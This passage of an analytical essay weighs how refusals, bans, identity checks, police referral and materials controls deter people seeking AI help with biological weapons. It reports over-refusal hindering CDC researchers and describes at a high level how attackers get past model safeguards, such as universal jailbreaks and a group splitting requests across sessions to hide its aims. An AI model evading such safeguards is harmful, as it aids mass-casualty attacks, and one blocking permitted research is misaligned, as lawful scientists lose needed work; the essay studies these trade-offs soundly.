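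How the delay is spread out matters as much as its length. A novice who makes two requests a day would need 50 days to make 100. He might first spend 30 days finding a universal jailbreak, which then works permanently. Or developers might keep repairing weaknesses, so that each request takes him an extra 0.3 days. Either way, the first 100 requests take 30 days longer.

| Time he is willing to spend | Useful days left after a single 30-day delay | Useful days left after a delay on every request |
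|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 | 37.5 |
| 200 days | 170 | 125 |

Recurring delays hold back patient attackers more than a single delay does, though a single delay works better against impatient ones. Because patient attackers are the main worry in mass-casualty misuse, frequent repairs and repeated bans may be more useful than a jailbreak test lasting a few hours or days would suggest.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it, which leaves out anyone who asks one question and gives up. The model holds the number of attempts fixed, and safeguards work only by using up time. It therefore doesn't account for fear of arrest or for people who switch to another kind of attack.

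They also simulated the discovery of a universal jailbreak while novices were partway through their projects. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the agreed limit, so a developer that could respond within a month would have time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The simulation assumed that the jailbreak would attract no new attackers. A model that helped people finish their projects in days would leave developers much less time to respond.

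### Why the few dominate the result

A cruder calculation is enough to show how a small group can determine the answer:

expected attacks per year = people who ask × share who persist × chance of avoiding a ban × chance that the help leads to a working attack

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year 1,000 people ask a model for help with a biological weapon. Of these, 990 are casual and 10 are determined. With the model's full help, a casual person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a working attack, and a determined person has a 1 in 100 chance. Bans permanently stop half of the casual people and a fifth of the determined ones before they get the help they need.

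| Cost of getting past the safeguards | Casual people who persist | Determined people who persist | People left after bans | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no bans | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.199 |
| One day of work | 99 | 9 | 57 | 0.077 |
| One month of work | 10 | 8 | 11 | 0.065 |

A one-day obstacle, together with bans, removes 94% of the people but only 61% of the expected attacks. Lengthening the obstacle from a day to a month removes 80% of the remaining people but reduces expected attacks by only 16%. Almost all of the risk then comes from determined people.

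In the last row, doubling the number of casual people who persist would raise the risk by less than 1%. Halving the number of determined people, or raising their chance of a ban from 20% to 60%, would halve the risk.

Some inputs are also much more uncertain than others. There might be one determined person a year or 100, and their chance of success might be one in ten or one in 1,000. Either uncertainty could change the answer by a factor of ten or more, which is larger than any likely error in the measured cost of a jailbreak. Testers can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard, but not how many determined people there are, and tests of a model's knowledge give only weak evidence of how often its help would lead to a working attack.

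### People who might give up

Moderate costs look more useful if most people who ask for this kind of help aren't determined. In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked about biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the people OpenAI noticed were roughly one in a million.

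According to Mediafax's *WSJ*, one chatbot user got detailed instructions for making the poison ricin and also mentioned killing his parents. People had sent similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, but those familiar with the exchanges couldn't tell whether the users were making real attempts or testing the models.

Many of these users were probably curious or briefly angry. A refusal may be enough to stop them, just as an advertisement warning that attacks for hire were illegal seems to have deterred some British gamers. But the report doesn't include the number of people who gave up after a refusal, and it covers only people OpenAI knew about, so it misses anyone who hid their purpose well.

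Two attackers in 2025 are known to have consulted chatbots. On 1 January, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before the vehicle exploded, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. In May, Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

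Neither man feared punishment, since both were ready to die. Both chose explosives, which fits the idea that easier methods draw people away from biology. It is unclear whether the chatbots made much difference. Livelsberger was in the special forces and presumably already knew something about explosives, and similar information is available elsewhere.

Forcing an attacker to make more requests also gives the developer more chances to notice him. If each request has a 5% chance of triggering a review, someone who needs 50 requests has about an 8% chance of avoiding review.

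A safeguard can save lives even if the people who give up on biology attack in another way. In the example, a month-long obstacle and bans stop 3.6 of the ten determined people each year. If all of them instead carried out ordinary attacks that killed five people each, 18 people would die. If a successful biological attack would kill 10,000, the safeguards would prevent 360 expected deaths from biological attacks.

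### People who carry on

An attacker has to succeed only once. With safeguards, at 0.065 expected attacks a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 48%, compared with 86% without them. Safeguards nearly halve that chance, but few people would consider the remaining risk acceptable.

A published jailbreak makes this worse because everyone can then use it without having to find their own. If the bans stayed in place, expected attacks in the example would double to 0.13 a year.

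People who use open-weight models don't have to persist for a month or risk a ban. A determined person in the example has an 80% chance of persisting that long and an 80% chance of avoiding a ban, so he has a 64% chance of getting the protected model's help. An open model would serve him equally well if its help were 64% as useful. Open models lag the best closed ones by only months, so safeguards on a closed model matter most when it can do something dangerous that no open model can do yet.

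The closest evidence about determined users comes from conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group hid its aims and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed them. It test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and asked Claude for the cause within hours.

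Anthropic banned the Yemeni group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. A Chinese military researcher ran a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude. Refusals presumably slowed the Yemeni group, and both users had other tools to use after a ban. But neither was a lone novice, and a person without colleagues or hardware might have stopped much sooner.

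### Skill without restraint

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a mass-casualty attack. He suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because someone able to release a plague probably has a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lack the skill. If a model could guide him through the work over weeks or months, he would have a virologist's ability but still lack the discipline and career that probably restrain a virologist.

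In the worked example, this would raise the casual people's chance of success. If it rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the same as for the determined people, an unprotected model would lead to ten attacks a year instead of 0.2. A one-day obstacle and bans would reduce that to about 0.57, and a one-month obstacle to about 0.11. Amodei's argument is therefore also a reason to value moderate deterrents, because deterring casual people prevents many more attacks once a model can supply the skill they lack.

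One reply is that models can't yet supply enough skill. Biosecurity experts have found that chatbots will describe how to obtain and modify pathogens, but SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that experts still think an attack would take considerable expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Tripling a chance of one in 3,000 would raise it only to one in 1,000. But he expected models to improve quickly and thought they were approaching the point where they could, without safeguards, guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process.

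The reply Amodei takes most seriously is that people with the ability may not use it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and doesn't suit military-style fantasies. It might also take months of patience, which most disturbed people lack. David Manheim, who runs a research association on long-term risks, similarly says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism.

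Amodei considers this "very flimsy protection" because motives can change, and because ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 have been willing to prepare for a long time. He would bet against an attack as soon as one became widely possible, but expects the risk to add up over several years and millions of people.

The point about patience weakens the case for safeguards as well as the case for alarm. Someone who can't face a day of jailbreaking probably wouldn't finish months of laboratory work, so many of the people a safeguard deters today may be people who would have failed anyway. If models shorten the rest of the project, that will no longer be true, and getting past the safeguard will take up a larger share of the total effort.

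McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five biological cases involving "working scientists" rather than disturbed loners. In 30 days of activity, the company found about 35 separate research efforts that might be a cause for concern. In one case, a researcher wanted help with a grant application to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity.

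Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of these researchers meant harm. It closed their accounts because they had combined sensitive research with attempts to hide their location and activities, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude might do both for an innocent reason.

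We can't tell much from these cases about how common dangerous novices are, because Anthropic published its most notable cases, and a beginner whose crude question Claude refused would probably not have been among them. But the cases suggest that a safety case limited to novices, like that of Clymer and colleagues, leaves out people who already worry developers.

### Comparing the available costs

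Each cost a defender can impose deters different people. The entries in this table are inferences from evidence about other kinds of attackers, because no one has tested these measures on people planning mass murder.

| Measure | Curiosity or a passing impulse | Lasting grievance, acting alone | Ideology, in an organised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger refusals | Often enough to stop him | Cost him time | Cost the group time, unless it has someone skilled at jailbreaking |
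| Account bans | Often enough to stop him | May send him to another model | Disrupt the work until the group opens new accounts |
| Identity checks | Likely to put him off | Make him reveal himself or borrow an identity | Weak if a member with a clean record can pass |
| Referral to police | Fear of arrest may be enough | Arrest can stop him even if the threat doesn't | May expose the group, or prompt it to attack early |
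| Control of materials | He rarely gets that far | Blocks him whichever model he used | Can delay the group, but money may help it find another supplier |

Identity checks raise an attacker's risk of exposure, but only if the person using an account is the one who opened it. Anthropic found criminals who used a stolen access key to run attacks for about three weeks. Someone with a stolen key can avoid the identity check, although a novice might not know how to get one.

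Developers appear to have used referral to police less than any other measure. OpenAI banned the accounts in the *Journal*'s report without telling the police, according to people familiar with the matter cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. US law generally doesn't require companies to notify the police. OpenAI's policy is to contact them when it identifies an "imminent and credible" risk of harm.

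That threshold suits a planned shooting better than a biological weapon. A person who needs months to make a weapon may not seem to pose an imminent danger until it is too late. If he is banned but not reported, he also learns that someone has noticed him and remains free to try another company's model.

Reporting every user a filter flags would swamp the police with harmless cases. Suppose ten of a model's 100 million users are planning mass murder, and the filter flags nine of them, along with one in 100,000 of the other users. The police would receive about 1,009 names, and fewer than 1% of those people would be dangerous. If human reviewers could clear 95% of the harmless users without clearing any of the nine, the list would shrink to about 59 names, and roughly one in seven would be dangerous. Police could reasonably investigate that many people, though reviewers would seldom be so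 accurate.

Referral to law enforcement can deter only users who know about it. Publishing the policy might deter undecided people, but it would also lead some careful attackers to use open-weight models instead and discourage innocent people from asking about poisons. Against an attacker prepared to die, referral helps mainly by getting him arrested before he can act.

Controls on materials work even if the attacker got his instructions from an open-weight model, a book or his own training. In the Palm Springs case, prosecutors alleged that another man had shipped Bartkus about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate, so a check on that purchase might have stopped him more reliably than a chatbot's refusal. For biology, Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. When he wrote, the US federal government did not require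 these companies to screen their orders. He supports such a requirement as a complement to safeguards on models.

Voluntary screening works poorly. If 36 of the 38 companies refused a suspicious order, a persistent buyer could still go to the other two. Screening also needs exceptions for laboratories with lawful reasons to order dangerous sequences, and a skilled attacker may already work in one of them.

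In Clymer and colleagues' model, these measures reduce risk in different ways. Refusals and bans raise E(r), the time an attacker spends getting past the safeguards. Controls on materials lower the chance of success with or without AI, so they reduce even the risk that existed before the AI model did. Better preparation for outbreaks lowers D, the damage from a successful attack.

Public health preparedness might also deter attackers. A 2026 RAND report, described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), counts it as deterrence as well as a response. If vaccines and treatment would save most of the victims, someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has less reason to choose a disease. Amodei doubts how much defence can do, because a disease spreads by itself while a response takes time to organise. Preparations also won't deter someone who overestimates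 what he can achieve and has never heard of them.

### The burden on lawful biologists

Refusals also affect people who mean no harm. During a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen. This account appears in Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* and The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026), which both draw on the same *Wall Street Journal* report. Neither article says how much work the researchers lost.

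The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI executives told staff models shouldn't refuse too often, because they feared blocking health researchers. The company also had a commercial reason to avoid annoying its customers.

Even a fairly accurate filter can be a nuisance. If it wrongly blocks one harmless request in 200, a biologist who makes 40 requests a day will have one blocked about every five days. An attacker with a single question will probably never encounter such an error, so the errors mostly affect the people who use the model most.

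Developers bear some of the cost too. Amodei says Anthropic's biological filters account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. He fears that companies will drop their filters to save money if competitors do the same. A determined attacker needs only one capable model without a filter, so each company that drops its filter makes the other companies' filters less useful.

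Tiered access could reduce the burden. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND report, told Axios that legitimate scientists, but not the public, should have access to the biological data most open to misuse. OpenAI already runs controlled access programmes for approved researchers. Anthropic has gone further by withholding its most capable model's protein design and some other biological research abilities from general use.

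Checking scientists' identities and institutions burdens attackers much more than lawful users. A biologist might spend an hour on paperwork once a year, while someone planning an attack would have to give a developer his real name or use a stolen identity. A stricter filter would interrupt the biologist every few days.

Vetting users wouldn't stop a trusted insider. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the Army microbiologist it blamed for the anthrax letters, he would have passed any reasonable check. Developers would still need to monitor approved users, who would have to accept that someone might read their unpublished research.

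Tiered access can also delay lawful users in an emergency. Researchers facing a new outbreak can't wait weeks for approval, so public health agencies would have to arrange access beforehand.
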